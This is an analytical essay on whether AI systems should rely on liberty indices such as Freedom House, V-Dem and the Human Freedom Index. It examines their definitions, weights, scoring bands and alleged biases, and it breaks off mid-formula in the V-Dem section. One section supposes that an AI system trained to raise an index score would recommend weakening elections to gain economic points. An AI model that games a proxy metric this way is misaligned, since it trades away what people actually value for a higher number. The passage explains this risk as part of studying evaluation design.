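# Should an AI system measure freedom with existing cross-national liberty indices?

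## What the question asks and how an index turns freedom into a number

A cross-national liberty index gives each country a single score for how free its people are. Policymakers, journalists and campaigners have relied on such scores since the 1970s, and researchers now use them to test language models, the systems behind chatbots. The indices are attractive because they cover nearly every country, come out every year, and save developers from having to define freedom themselves. But the scores depend on the publisher's definition of freedom. An assumption about what freedom is, or about which freedoms matter more, is a contested prior if an index relies on it and informed people reject it. Whether an AI system can use an index without taking on its contested priors depends on how the publisher calculates the scores and what the system does with them.

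Three indices matter most here. Freedom House, an American nonprofit founded in 1941, publishes *Freedom in the World*, whose first edition covered 1972. According to Freedom House's *FAQ*, the index now covers 195 countries and 13 territories and gives each up to four points on each of 25 questions about political rights and civil liberties.

V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy) is an academic project headquartered at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden that began releasing data in the mid-2010s. Its latest release covers 179 countries for 2025, with records going back to 1789, and relies largely on ratings by country experts, typically five or more per question.

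The Cato Institute in Washington and the Fraser Institute in Canada, two think tanks that favour free markets, have jointly published the *Human Freedom Index* since 2015. The eleventh edition (Vásquez, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) scores 165 jurisdictions for 2023 on 87 indicators, each of which is one question or statistic that feeds into the index.

### Three ideas of freedom, and democracy

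Philosophers disagree about what these scores should measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) sets out the main positions. Negative liberty is the absence of interference or coercion by others. Positive liberty is the real ability to direct one's own life, alone or through collective self-government. Republican liberty means not being subject to anyone's arbitrary power, even if its holder never uses it.

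Suppose an unelected ruler governs a small country and leaves people alone. Nobody censors the newspapers, the police are polite, and taxes are low, but the ruler could end all of this tomorrow by decree. The inhabitants are largely free by the negative standard but already unfree by the republican one because, like the slave of a kindly master, they are subject to someone else's will. Whether they are free by the positive standard depends on what positive freedom means. If it means collective self-government, they lack it. If it means governing one's own life, the example doesn't tell us enough to decide, since it leaves out, for instance, whether people formed their aims by reflection or under manipulation. Garnett, in *Unity and Disunity in the Positive Tradition*, remarks that the term covers a variety of seemingly distinct goods, from usable options to self-realisation, so anyone building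 an index of "positive liberty" would first have to choose what to measure.

Hong Kong comes close to being a real case. Its residents have never chosen their government in a fully democratic election, yet it ranked third in the world on the *Human Freedom Index* for 2011, and an earlier edition from the Cato Institute called it an outlier from the strong correlation between freedom and democracy. It now ranks 53rd overall and 143rd for freedom of association and assembly, according to the publishers' press release, *New ranking shows freedom has declined*. A republican would say that the high rank reflected freedoms that Beijing merely permitted and could withdraw, as it later did. Several defenders of negative liberty reply that a person's negative freedom depends partly on how probable future interference is, so people under arbitrary power are less free even in the negative sense. But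 this reply helps an index only if its indicators reflect that probability, and a record of what officials did last year may not.

The conceptions also differ over what counts as a constraint. In 1967 the legal philosopher Gerald MacCallum proposed that every claim about freedom has the same form: some agent is free from some constraint to do or become something. People who seem to disagree about freedom are filling in these three parts differently. The hard case is whether poverty counts as a constraint. The economist Friedrich von Hayek held that impersonal economic forces do not coerce anyone. The philosopher G. A. Cohen replied, in effect, that a person who cannot pay for a jacket and tries to carry it out of the shop will soon meet interference from the shopkeeper or the police. Each side thinks it is describing freedom accurately, and deciding whether an index should include economic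 hardship means choosing between them.

Democracy is also distinct from freedom, since it concerns who rules and how they come to rule, and a majority can vote to oppress a permanent minority. Yana Gorokhovskaia, Freedom House's research director, says in the Carnegie Council podcast interview *Democracy in Retreat* (2026) that people can exercise the most freedom in a democracy, but that the two are not the same thing. Publishers differ in how they treat democracy. Freedom House gives political rights 40 of its 100 points. Vásquez and colleagues treat democracy as outside their index and report that the two correlate strongly. V-Dem measures democracy by five definitions, and serves as a liberty index only because some of those definitions include free expression, the rule of law and individual liberties.

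### From an idea to a score

Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, distinguish four levels in how social scientists turn a word such as "democracy" into a number, and the same levels apply to an index of freedom. The background concept is the full range of meanings people attach to the word. The systematised concept is the particular formulation that one research group adopts, usually with an explicit definition. Indicators are the procedures for scoring cases, and scores are the results of applying them.

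The first judgement in building an index is whose meanings of freedom to include. Freedom House answers the charge of Western bias by pointing to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948, and Gorokhovskaia adds that governments hold themselves to that benchmark. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Americans made up the list, but a weaker one to a critic who takes the whole Declaration seriously. Gorokhovskaia says the method draws on all the rights in the Declaration, but two of them, the rights to social security and to an adequate standard of living, are not among the seven topics that Freedom House scores.

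Choosing the systematised concept settles most of the philosophical questions, often in a single sentence. Vásquez and colleagues define freedom as "negative liberty or the absence of coercive constraint", and by this definition the unelected ruler's subjects are mostly free. McMahon and Dowd (2014), who helped plan this index, complain in *Human Freedom from Pericles to Measurement* that earlier measures blurred several definitions of freedom and confused freedom with "other good things". A clearer definition is a real gain, but it is no less open to dispute. Adcock and Collier warn researchers against claiming that the ordinary meaning of a word rules out every formulation except their own.

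They also treat validity as a relation between the scores and the systematised concept, and disputes about the background concept as important but separate. Their example is Mexico before 2000, when one party had long dominated. If a researcher scored it 5 out of 10 for democracy, one critic might say that 5 misstates how Mexico did by the researcher's own definition, and another might say that the definition is wrong. Only the first would be disputing the measurement. An index can therefore be entirely valid in this technical sense and still carry a contested prior, so evidence of validity cannot by itself show that an index is neutral.

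Choosing indicators requires judging what to measure and which direction counts as more freedom. Vásquez and colleagues include the size of government and sound money among their twelve areas. A reader who thinks that taxes buy schooling, and that schooling widens people's choices, may think that, within some range, larger government should raise a freedom score where the index lowers it. Freedom House leaves out hurricanes and droughts unless, for example, a government uses the disaster as a pretext to cancel elections. This exclusion fits the view that only other people can make someone unfree, but those who equate freedom with ability would reject it.

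Someone still has to decide whether a country deserves a 2 or a 3, which can mean judging how many arrests of reporters it takes before a press stops being mostly free. Freedom House's analysts defend their proposed scores at annual review meetings, and its staff make the final decision. Such procedures can make the scores consistent across countries, but people still set the severity scale.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, applied this scheme to the evaluation of generative AI. They argue that evaluators face the same problem as political scientists, because qualities such as "reasoning" or "stereotyping" are abstract, often contested, and impossible to observe directly. Their running example is text that demeans social groups. The background concept covers every group and every sense of "demeaning". To systematise it, an evaluator picks particular groups, adopts a definition,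 and draws on fields such as sociolinguistics to identify observable patterns, such as sentences that equate a group with an animal or a disease. Annotators then follow written guidelines to count how often each pattern occurs in the system's output. Each count is an indicator, and the total is the measurement.

Wallach and colleagues value the separate second step because outsiders can argue with it. A disabled person who reads the list of patterns can object that it leaves out being called "inspirational", without reading any code. AI researchers, they say, usually skip this step. Two widely used tests for stereotypes, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, were built straight from a loose definition and the judgements of crowdworkers, so nobody can say exactly what they measure. A developer who plugs a downloaded liberty index into an evaluation makes a related jump. The index does have a systematised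 concept behind it, but somebody else chose that concept for another purpose. Wallach and colleagues caution against this sort of borrowing. They say AI researchers should adopt the social sciences' way of measuring, not their ready-made instruments.

Adding the counts together, which they treat as the easy part of their example, gives a comparison with an animal the same weight as a comparison with a disease, and somebody might disagree with that weighting.

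### Two countries, three indicators

The formula that combines indicators into an index is its aggregation rule, and its weights set how much each indicator counts. Adcock and Collier place all indices, however complex, at the level of indicators, which makes the weights easy to overlook. An invented example shows how the weights can affect an index. Countries A and B each receive scores from 0 to 10 for press freedom, fair elections and economic freedom, and nobody disputes the scores.

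| | Press freedom | Fair elections | Economic freedom | Index, equal weights | Index, half the weight on economic freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 9 | 8 | 4 | 7.00 | 6.25 |
| Country B | 6 | 4 | 9 | 6.33 | 7.00 |

With equal weights A is the freer country. If economic freedom takes half the weight and the other two a quarter each, B is. The general condition is simple. A leads B by 3 points on the press and by 4 on elections, and trails by 5 on the economy, so A ranks higher whenever

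3 × (weight on press) + 4 × (weight on elections) > 5 × (weight on economy).

If press freedom and elections split the remaining weight equally, the ranking of A and B flips once economic freedom gets more than about 41 per cent. Whether it should get more than that depends on how much a free press is worth compared with a free market, which a researcher cannot learn from further facts about A or B.

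Equal weights don't make an index neutral, because the scale of each indicator acts as a hidden weight. Suppose the publisher rescales the economic scores, as is common, so that the lowest country in the data gets 0 and the highest gets 10. If those countries are A and B, A's 4 becomes 0 and B's 9 becomes 10, and with equal weights B now wins by 6.67 to 5.67. Averaging is also a choice, since it lets a good score on trade make up for a rigged election. A reader who thinks nothing makes up for a rigged election would want a different formula.

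A third country with scores of 5, 3 and 3 trails both A and B on every indicator, so it comes last under any set of positive weights. Freedom House uses this kind of case when it compares North Korea with Finland to argue that freedom can be measured. The example is fair, but it is the easiest one available, because weights matter for countries that do well on some indicators and badly on others.

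Something like the toy example happens in practice. The *2025 State of World Liberty Index* (2025) combines existing indices under new weights, giving a press freedom score from Reporters Without Borders the same weight as each component of Freedom House's civil liberties score. It leaves out political and electoral rights, which it gives as the main reason its ranking differs from Freedom House's. Freedom House itself uses two weightings. Its 100-point total gives civil liberties 60 points and political rights 40, but its label of Free, Partly Free or Not Free weights the two equally, so a point of political rights counts for more in the label than in the total.

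### What an AI system might use an index for

How much this matters depends on how the index is used. Wallach and colleagues argue that an instrument valid enough in one context may fail in another, so users must examine it afresh each time, and that the standard of evidence should rise with the stakes. An AI system could use a liberty index in at least four ways, each more demanding than the last.

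The least demanding way for an AI system to use an index is to cite it as a source. For example, if a user asks about the United States, the system can reply that V-Dem gave the country 0.57 out of 1 on its Liberal Democracy index for 2025, down from 0.75 the year before. That reply is true however liberal democracy is defined. The index only has to be a genuine publication with a method the system can describe, and the user can still disagree with the method. Leaving out the attribution is a problem because it presents the score as a fact about the country.

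A tester can use an index to sort countries into groups and compare how a model treats them, for example by checking whether it criticises the leaders of free and unfree countries equally readily. Nobody can then discount the index case by case, because it has already shaped the groups. The comparison doesn't need exact scores and can tolerate a few misplaced countries, but the groups must differ in freedom more than in other things, which is hard to achieve. Vásquez and colleagues report an average income per head of $53,635 in the freest quarter of jurisdictions and $14,201 in the least free. A model that treats the two groups differently may be responding to wealth, or to how much English text about each country was in its training data.

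A tester who uses an index as an answer key relies on it much more heavily, treating it as correct and counting a model's departures from it as errors. The index becomes an evaluation target, a standard for judging the model's answers. Every score then has to be right, including those in the middle of the table, where the weights decide the order. A model that puts B above A fails under one set of weights and passes under the other, even though its knowledge of both countries is the same. Random error also matters more. V-Dem's low and high estimates for the United States in 2025 are 0.51 and 0.62, so a key that accepts only 0.57 would mark down answers that the publisher considers plausible. A model that reasons like a republican about an unelected but mild ruler would also lose points for its view of freedom.

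An index's most demanding job is to serve as an objective, the quantity that developers train or instruct a system to increase. The weights then determine how much of one freedom the system can trade for another. Under equal weights, a policy that lowers country A's elections score from 8 to 6 and raises its economic freedom score from 4 to 7 raises the index from 7.00 to 7.33, so a system rewarded for the index has reason to recommend it. An index that describes the world well enough may still be a bad guide to changing it, because it is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people care about. Its publishers checked it against countries as they are and had no occasion to check it against countries that somebody had changed to score well.

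### What "without importing contested priors" would require

The demand has a strong reading and a weak one. On the strong reading, no disputed assumption may enter the measure. The case of the unelected ruler shows how demanding this is. Republicans would object to a high score for that country, many defenders of negative liberty would object to a low one, and a middling score would rest on a compromise that neither side proposed. *Objectivity of Measurement in Political Science* (Crasnow 2025), a philosopher's commentary on a dispute about democracy indices, reaches a similar conclusion by considering method. Researchers always have to decide how to conceive of democracy, which indicators to use and how to combine them, and Crasnow concludes that some subjectivity "appears to be ineliminable". She borrows the term "mixed claims" from the philosopher Anna Alexandrova for statements that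 are both moral and empirical, and "Country A is freer than country B" is surely one of them.

Some theorists have tried to meet the strong standard by counting the options open to people without ranking their worth, but even they must decide what counts as one option. The strong reading does allow a partial ranking, in which one country ranks above another only if it leads on every indicator. A and B could not be ranked against each other this way. Even the remaining comparisons could fail if a critic added another indicator, perhaps for hunger, on which the leading country did worse.

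The weak reading permits disputed assumptions if the user discloses them and shows that the result does not depend on them. Wallach and colleagues already ask for disclosure, writing that measurements should always come with clear descriptions of the concept, the instruments and the checks on validity. Showing that the result does not depend on the assumptions takes more work, because someone has to recompute it under other weights, and preferably with an index that rests on another conception of freedom, and see whether it holds. The claim that A is freer than B fails this test, while the claim that both are freer than the third country passes, at least for any positive weights on those three indicators.

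Choosing which alternative weightings to try also requires judgement. If every conceivable weighting counts, including one that ignores elections, few interesting results will survive. Adcock and Collier hold that the meanings in use at a given time limit which formulations a researcher can plausibly adopt, but they do not say what limits this sets on the weight given to a free press. The weak reading therefore reduces the room for disagreement without eliminating it, and an honest user would report the range of weights along with the result.

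The weak reading applies to each result drawn from an index, rather than to the index as a whole. A comparison between the freest and least free groups of countries might hold under every reasonable set of weights, while the order of two countries ranked next to each other does not. The test is manageable when the index is used to sort countries, because the tester can list the groups and rerun the comparison. It is far harder to pass when the index is a system's objective, because the result is then whatever the system does to raise the score. A system that searches for the easiest way to raise the score will tend to find trades, such as fairer elections for freer markets, where the choice of weights determines whether the score goes up.

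## Freedom in the World: 25 questions scored by Freedom House

Anyone can work out the weights in *Freedom in the World*, because Freedom House publishes its questions, its scores and the rule that turns scores into labels. Freedom House (2026) explains the method of the latest edition, which covers 2025.

### From questions to scores

Ten of the 25 questions, each worth up to four points, concern political rights: three on elections, four on political pluralism and participation, and three on how the government functions, including corruption. The other fifteen concern civil liberties: four on expression and belief, three on association, four on the rule of law, and four on personal autonomy. Each question has subquestions, such as whether journalists censor themselves or whether police beat detainees. Analysts may skip subquestions that don't fit the country, and no formula converts the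 answers into a score.

One further question can only lower a country's score. Analysts may subtract up to 4 points from political rights if a government or occupying power is deliberately changing the ethnic make-up of a place to destroy a culture or tip the political balance. Freedom House's *Countries and Territories*, the online list of current scores, gives China −2 out of 40 for political rights and South Sudan −4.

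For the 2026 edition, 134 analysts drafted the scores and reports, using news coverage, academic work, reports by campaign groups, professional contacts and research on the ground. At regional review meetings, the analysts, Freedom House staff and a panel drawn from 28 expert advisers aim for consensus. Freedom House concedes that "an element of subjectivity is unavoidable", but unlike V-Dem, it publishes a single number for each question without a margin of error.

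Analysts start from last year's score and typically change it only when an event that year justifies it, such as a crackdown on the media or a country's first fair election, though they occasionally register a slow drift. This rule keeps scores from jumping when a new analyst takes over. It also makes the yearly changes better grounded than the scores themselves, because analysts have to defend each change by pointing to events, while a mistaken score from years ago can remain until something draws attention to it.

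According to Freedom House's press release *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026), 54 countries lost points in 2025 and 35 gained. Finland scored 100 out of 100 and South Sudan scored 0. The United States fell 3 points to 81, its lowest score since the 100-point scale began in 2002. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) labels 88 countries Free, 48 Partly Free and 59 Not Free.

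### Two sets of weights

Every question is worth up to 4 points, so a topic's weight depends on how many questions cover it. Property rights and private business share a single question. Free media and trade unions have one question each, and each question makes up 4 per cent of the total. Unions and the press therefore count equally, even if nobody at Freedom House ever judged them equally important.

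National elections affect a country's total score by more than the points given for the elections themselves. Under functioning of government, Freedom House also scores whether freely elected leaders actually determine policy, and that score normally can't exceed the average of the scores for the executive and legislative elections. Suppose a country has 4 points on each of these three questions, and then the army removes both the president and the legislature. If both election scores fall to 0, the policy score normally has to fall to 0 too, and the country loses 12 points instead of 8.

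The label weights political rights (40 points) and civil liberties (60 points) equally, so each political rights point counts about one and a half times as much as a civil liberties point. This weighting can reverse a ranking based on total points. Monaco, where a hereditary prince holds executive power, has 25 points for political rights and 57 for civil liberties, for a total of 82. The United States has 32 and 49, for a total of 81. If the two categories count equally, Monaco scores 78.8 and the United States scores 80.8.

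The label also depends on a conversion table in Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2016* (2016). In 2020, Freedom House stopped presenting the intermediate ratings as separate findings, but it still uses the same formula.

| Rating | Political rights points | Civil liberties points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36–40 | 53–60 |
| 2 | 30–35 | 44–52 |
| 3 | 24–29 | 35–43 |
| 4 | 18–23 | 26–34 |
| 5 | 12–17 | 17–25 |
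| 6 | 6–11 | 8–16 |
| 7 | 5 or fewer | 0–7 |

A country is Free if its two ratings average 2.5 or less, Partly Free if they average 3.0 to 5.0, and Not Free if they average 5.5 or more. The table gives some odd results when applied to the current scores.

| | Political rights | Civil liberties | Total | Total if halves count equally | Ratings | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bolivia | 30 | 39 | 69 | 70.0 | 2 and 3 | Free |
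| Albania | 28 | 41 | 69 | 69.2 | 3 and 3 | Partly Free |
| Lesotho | 31 | 36 | 67 | 68.8 | 2 and 3 | Free |
| Turkey | 16 | 16 | 32 | 33.3 | 5 and 6 | Not Free |
| Pakistan | 12 | 20 | 32 | 31.7 | 5 and 5 | Partly Free |

Bolivia and Albania have the same total score, but only Bolivia is rated Free, because more of its points are for political rights. Albania would also be rated Free with 2 more points for political rights or 3 more for civil liberties, again a ratio of one and a half to one.

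Two reversals in the table come from the bands rather than the weights, because a band treats all scores between two cut-offs the same. Albania is ahead of Lesotho on the 100-point total and also when political rights and civil liberties count equally, but only Lesotho is rated Free. Turkey and Pakistan have the same total, and equal weighting puts Turkey ahead, but Turkey is Not Free and Pakistan is Partly Free. Turkey is at the top of a civil liberties band, and one more point there would make it Partly Free.

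The three countries that rose to Free in this edition all just reached the threshold. Bolivia and Malawi have exactly the 30 political rights points they need, and Fiji has exactly the 44 civil liberties points it needs. Liberia is still Partly Free because it is one civil liberties point short.

The cut-offs also affect Freedom House's best-known statistic, that 21 per cent of the world's people live in Free countries, down from 46 per cent two decades ago. Most of that fall comes from the relabelling of India, which has nearly a fifth of the world's population and was Free in 2005 but is now Partly Free. India has 31 points for political rights and 31 for civil liberties, and 4 more for civil liberties would make it Free again and bring the figure back to almost 40 per cent. India lost 14 points over the period, a decline its government disputes, but the percentage would be the same if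 it had lost 40.

The labels are therefore a poor way to sort countries near the boundaries when testing a language model. A tester can avoid them by grouping countries by points and leaving a gap between the groups. The total would still be split 40–60 between political rights and civil liberties, but the tester can easily vary that weighting because both scores are public.

### Liberal democracy as a premise

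Freedom House states its premise that "freedom for all people is best achieved in liberal democratic societies". Its scores can't test this claim because they count elections and party competition as parts of freedom, so liberal democracies score higher partly by definition. A researcher could test it with a measure of freedom that left out elections.

The premise affects how the country with the mild unelected ruler described earlier is rated. It would presumably get 0 on the three election questions, on the opposition's chance of winning power, on freedom from domination by unaccountable rulers, and on whether elected leaders set policy. Even with full marks on everything else, it would have 16 points for political rights and 60 for civil liberties. That gives ratings of 5 and 1, an average of 3.0 and the label Partly Free. Its total would be 76, while Bolivia is labelled Free with 69,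 so the two countries rank in opposite order by points and by label.

Until the 2018 edition, Freedom House gave traditional monarchies without parties or elections up to 4 extra points if they genuinely consulted the public. It then dropped the bonus and now deals with consultation elsewhere in its method. The change affected very few countries, but it removed the only part of the scoring that explicitly credited an alternative to elections.

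Freedom House's scoring gives more weight to practice than to law. That suits a reader who wants to know how much interference people suffer. Republican theorists may object, because they think a legal guarantee that stops officials from interfering at will matters even in a year when no official interferes.

### Questions that take a side

Most of the civil liberties questions ask about interference by governments or by private actors such as criminal gangs and violent spouses. Some ask about more than interference or take a position on a current political dispute. The question on personal social freedoms asks whether the government controls family size "by criminalizing or imposing abortion", and whether it restricts gender expression. The question on unions covers strikes and collective bargaining. The question on equality of opportunity and economic exploitation asks whether "persistent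 socioeconomic conditions" keep people from rising to higher incomes.

Opponents of abortion will reject the first of these even if they hold a purely negative view of liberty. They think a ban protects one person from another, as a law against assault does, so the disagreement is about whose freedom counts. The social mobility question raises the older dispute between Hayek and Cohen over whether economic conditions can make a person unfree. Freedom House leans towards Cohen's view that they can, which is hard to reconcile with its reason for leaving out hurricanes. In its FAQ, Freedom House says the index is mainly about restriction by human beings "in the most immediate sense", and persistent socioeconomic conditions hardly fit that description. Under the same question, Freedom House also penalises state ownership and price-setting that limit opportunity, which is a concern free-market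 readers share.

Some of this content was added after 2016. That year's checklist covered whether the government decided how many children a couple could have, but not abortion. It mentioned gender expression only in connection with private institutions, and it covered economic benefits for particular groups but not social mobility in general. Freedom House says it introduces such changes gradually to keep scores comparable. Analysts normally change a score only in response to a real-world event, though, so an old score may remain after its question has changed.

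Conservatives have strongly criticized Freedom House. *Freedom House Turns Partisan* (2018), an essay from the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, reviews the reports on the United States, Britain, Israel, Denmark and Poland. It objects that Freedom House treats disputes over immigration, union law, abortion and gender as matters of human rights, and so takes them away from voters. One example is the criticism of "right to work" laws in the report on the United States. These laws, which 28 states had adopted, stop employers from requiring workers to join a union or pay dues.

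The essay is persuasive about the wording of the reports but much weaker about the scores. It quotes passages its authors dislike, but it doesn't show that the disputed policies hurt any country's score, except in the case of Israel, whose civil liberties rating worsened after a law on foreign-funded groups. It also doesn't check whether Freedom House treats left-wing governments more leniently.

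Giannone (2010), in *Political and ideological aspects in the measurement of democracy*, finds a neoconservative bias, which is nearly the opposite complaint. Giannone bases this on the organisation's cultural and economic background and the changes in its checklists over the years, not on a statistical test of the scores. The two complaints don't cancel out, since one concerns immigration and abortion in rich democracies and the other concerns the political outlook of the organisation as a whole.

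Freedom House defends its questions mainly by citing the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which supports some of them better than others. The Declaration includes genuine periodic elections, property, asylum, free consent to marriage and the right to join a trade union. Anyone who objects to the question on unions therefore has to disagree with the Declaration too, except on strikes, which it doesn't mention. It also doesn't mention abortion or gender expression. And it contains no weights, so it gives no basis for deciding whether unions should count as much as the press, or whether political rights should make up 40 or 50 per cent of the score.

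Freedom House adds that people "of all regions and cultures" want these rights and can exercise them responsibly. Even if that is true of every right on the list, people may rank the rights differently.

The three questions on unions, personal social freedoms and economic opportunity carry at most 12 of the 100 points, so dropping all three cannot reverse the order of two countries more than 12 points apart. Finland would stay far above North Korea, but Bolivia and Albania could easily change places. Freedom House has published scores for every question since the 2013 edition, so a user who rejects some of the questions can leave them out and recompute the totals.

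### Do friends of the United States score higher?

Recalculating the index cannot remove bias in the underlying scores, and the early scores were largely one man's work. Zerndt (2021), in *Historicizing the comparative survey of freedom*, used archival records to show that the political scientist Raymond Gastil produced the first surveys from his own hunches and impressions, contrary to Freedom House's later account of a scientific method involving several scholars. Gastil himself described the method in 1990 as "a loose, intuitive rating system". A team of analysts took over the scoring at about that time.

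Bollen and Paxton (2000), in *Subjective Measures of Liberal Democracy*, looked for errors peculiar to individual judges in widely used democracy ratings from 1972 to 1988. If all of one judge's ratings of a country are higher than other judges' ratings would predict, the shared excess probably comes from the judge, and a statistical model can estimate it separately from the country's level of democracy. Bollen and Paxton considered three possible causes: judges have different information, interpret it differently, or translate the same verdict into different numbers. They found systematic errors that varied with traits of the countries, which is good evidence that the judges of that period were not interchangeable. This finding is not a test of favouritism towards American allies, and the method would miss any error that all the judges shared.

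Later researchers tested for favouritism directly. In simplified form, they estimate an equation such as

Freedom House score = a + b × (score on another index) + c × (closeness to the United States) + error.

If c is above zero, Freedom House rates countries with close ties to the United States better than their scores on the other index would predict. Steiner (2016), in *Comparing Freedom House Democracy Scores to Alternative Indices*, used several other indices and several measures of closeness, including alliances, and split the data at the end of the Cold War. The evidence of a substantial bias was strong and consistent up to 1988. From 1989 it was less consistent but still suggested bias. The later data mostly end in 2000, and Steiner warns against applying the result to recent editions.

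Such tests depend on the other indices being right, or at least not wrong in the same direction. The same pattern could appear if Freedom House measures democracy better and the United States befriends democracies, but Steiner thinks this is very unlikely to explain results across so many indices and measures. Steiner deliberately leaves aside whether all these indices share a Western idea of democracy, so finding no bias would not have tested that idea.

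Bush (2017), in *The Politics of Rating Freedom*, used archives, interviews and statistics to study why Americans came to trust the ratings. With data for 1972 to 2004, Bush found that countries that voted with the United States more often at the UN scored better with Freedom House than in Polity, an academic index of political regimes. In a summary for the *Washington Post*, *Should we trust democracy ratings?*, Bush argues that Freedom House and American foreign policy share an idea of what democracy is, and that American audiences adopted the ratings because the ratings matched ideas they already held. If so, vetting analysts for political bias would not remove the pattern, because analysts could produce it by applying the shared definition honestly, without intending to favour allies.

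The newest study, Royce's *Freedom House Ratings’ Distortion by US Attitude*, reports the largest effect. It compares the ratings for 1972 to 2018 with two components of Polity, and measures American attitudes by UN votes and arms transfers. Over the whole period, the effect of American attitudes on the ratings was 47 to 62 per cent as large as that of regime type, depending on the statistic. For 2014 to 2018, it was 67 to 130 per cent as large.

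There are good reasons to doubt that the effect is that big. The two components measure competition for executive office and in political participation, so a country with free worship and honest courts may deserve a better score from Freedom House than they predict. If such countries also tend to vote with the United States, the equation will count their civil liberties as bias. Royce runs a version that compares each country with itself over time, which removes any fixed difference but not one that changes as a country liberalises. Royce also rejects V-Dem as a comparison on the grounds that it favours American allies, citing its ranking of Qatar above Russia and Montenegro above Serbia. Excluding an index because its results look too pro-American makes it easier to find that Freedom House is pro-American. The article comes from a university in Moscow and is openly hostile to Freedom House,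 which Russia declared an "undesirable organization" in 2024. The regressions could still be right, and the direction of the effect they find agrees with Steiner and Bush.

The evidence of bias towards American allies is thus strong for the Cold War and suggestive for the 1990s. After 2004 it depends on Royce. None of these studies covers the 2026 edition, in which close American partners such as Egypt and Saudi Arabia score 18 and 9 points. Low scores for a few partners don't rule out a bias, since they might score even lower without the partnership. For an AI developer, such a bias matters most if the index is used as an answer key, because a model that judged an ally more harshly than Freedom House would lose marks.

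### Who pays for the scores

Freedom House's funding also raises suspicion of bias. Using Bush's data and Freedom House's own accounts, Royce reports that the US government supplied about 38 per cent of the organisation's funding in 1991–92 and 92 per cent in 2020–21, and concludes that Freedom House is "functionally part of the USG". But the measured bias doesn't match the funding very closely. Steiner found the clearest bias before 1989, earlier than any of these figures, and weaker signs in the 1990s, when the government's share was rising. Royce's larger estimates of bias for 2014 to 2018 fit the funding better. Freedom House has also lowered the United States' score by 12 points since 2005, under presidents of both parties.

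Freedom House says the 2026 edition "receives no government funding" and relies on foundations, individuals and corporations, including the Dutch Postcode Lottery and the Charles F. Kettering Foundation. That statement covers only the report, not the whole organisation. Freedom House's *FIW 2017 Acknowledgements* (2017) also lists private donors, including the Smith Richardson Foundation and the Lilly Endowment, at a time when the government was providing around 90 per cent of the organisation's funding.

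To save money, Freedom House has shortened many country reports in the 2025 and 2026 editions, and some now contain only key developments. A developer who wants to know why a country got a 2 instead of a 3 may no longer find the reason in the report.

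## V-Dem: expert ratings combined by a statistical model

Freedom House settles each score at a meeting and publishes a single number. V-Dem's experts work separately and don't have to agree. V-Dem keeps their individual ratings and combines them with a measurement model, a statistical model that estimates a country's true level while allowing for strict, lenient and unreliable raters. Each published estimate has a margin of error. V-Dem's researchers decide what to ask the experts and how to combine their answers, and most of the contested prior assumptions come from those decisions.

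### Five definitions of democracy

V-Dem sets out to measure democracy, not freedom as such. In *Methodology*, Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2026) write that scholars agree on little about democracy beyond a vague notion of rule by the people. They find seven principles of democracy in the literature and publish an index for five of them. The electoral index covers free elections and the freedoms they need. The liberal index adds individual rights and checks on the executive, and each of the other three adds direct participation, reasoned public debate or equality between social groups.

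The researchers found no defensible way to fully measure the remaining two principles, the majoritarian (a majority must be able to carry out its will) and the consensual (a majority must not disregard minorities). People who think democracy is majority rule therefore have no V-Dem index that represents their view. They may also object to the liberal index, which rates a country higher when its courts can limit the elected government.

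Some of V-Dem's smaller indices, whose indicators are listed in V-Dem (2026), come closer to measuring freedom. The civil liberties index is the best match for negative liberty. It covers torture and political killings, political liberties such as uncensored media and the right to form parties, and private liberties such as movement, religion and property. None of its indicators concerns elections, so the country with the mild unelected ruler could score close to 1 (the maximum) if the ruler tolerated opposition parties. The freedom of expression index is narrower, with eight indicators on the media, public discussion, and academic and cultural life.

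The Liberal Democracy index combines a measure of elections with a liberal component. This component is the plain average of three scores: equality before the law and individual liberty, judicial constraints on the executive, and legislative constraints on the executive. Two of these scores concern whether courts and legislators can hold the ruler to the law, which is close to what republicans mean by freedom. A country whose ruler can undo everything by decree would score about 0.33 on the component, even with full marks for equality before the law and individual liberty.

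A country could therefore score near 1 on one V-Dem index and 0.33 on another, so choosing between them means choosing a conception of freedom. Both indices include property rights but cover little else of economic freedom, leaving out taxes, trade and business regulation.

### One question and its raters

*The V–Dem Measurement Model* (Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues, 2026) explains the method with a question about political killings. The question asks whether people are free from killings that the state or its agents commit without due process in order to eliminate political opponents. Experts choose one of five answers.

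| Answer | How common the killings are | What top leaders do |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not respected | Systematic | Typically incite and approve them |
| 1, weakly respected | Frequent | Do not actively work to prevent them |
| 2, somewhat respected | Occasional | Typically do not incite or approve them |
| 3, mostly respected | A few isolated cases | Do not incite or approve them |
| 4, fully respected | None | |

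The scale combines the number of killings with the leaders' attitude to them. If a country's president ordered a single murder, no answer fits, and the expert rating that country has to decide whether the number or the attitude matters more.

V-Dem recruited an average of 5.1 experts per country and topic for the latest release. At least three in five should be citizens or permanent residents of that country, except where that would endanger them or where independent local experts are hard to find. V-Dem turns away people with close ties to parties, senior officials or politically affiliated think tanks. Three quarters of its experts have doctorates, and about 70 per cent work at universities. Experts also state their confidence in each rating on a scale from 1 to 100.

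V-Dem keeps the experts' names secret because some governments might punish them and others might try to influence them. Outsiders can download the individual ratings but can't check who gave them.

Experts who know the same facts may still give different answers, since one may choose "mostly respected" where another chooses "somewhat respected". A simple average could make a country look bad merely because its raters were strict. V-Dem needs several experts to rate the same cases so that it can tell strict raters from bad governments. It has many such cases within each country, because the experts on that country rate many of the same years.

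To make ratings comparable across countries, V-Dem relies partly on experts who rate a second country over a long period. Coppedge and colleagues give their number as 600 in one place and 700 in another. V-Dem also encourages experts to rate vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary countries. A vignette for this question might say that the police killed two opposition activists last year without orders from above. Everyone who rates it has the same information, so different answers suggest different standards or carelessness. V-Dem tries to write vignettes that fall near the border between two answers, because these reveal the most about a rater's standards.

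### The measurement model

The model treats freedom from political killings as a continuous quantity, z, that nobody can observe directly. Each expert perceives z with some error and compares that perception with a set of personal thresholds, which mark the borders between neighbouring answers. In one of the two forms that Pemstein and colleagues give, the probability that an expert chooses answer k is

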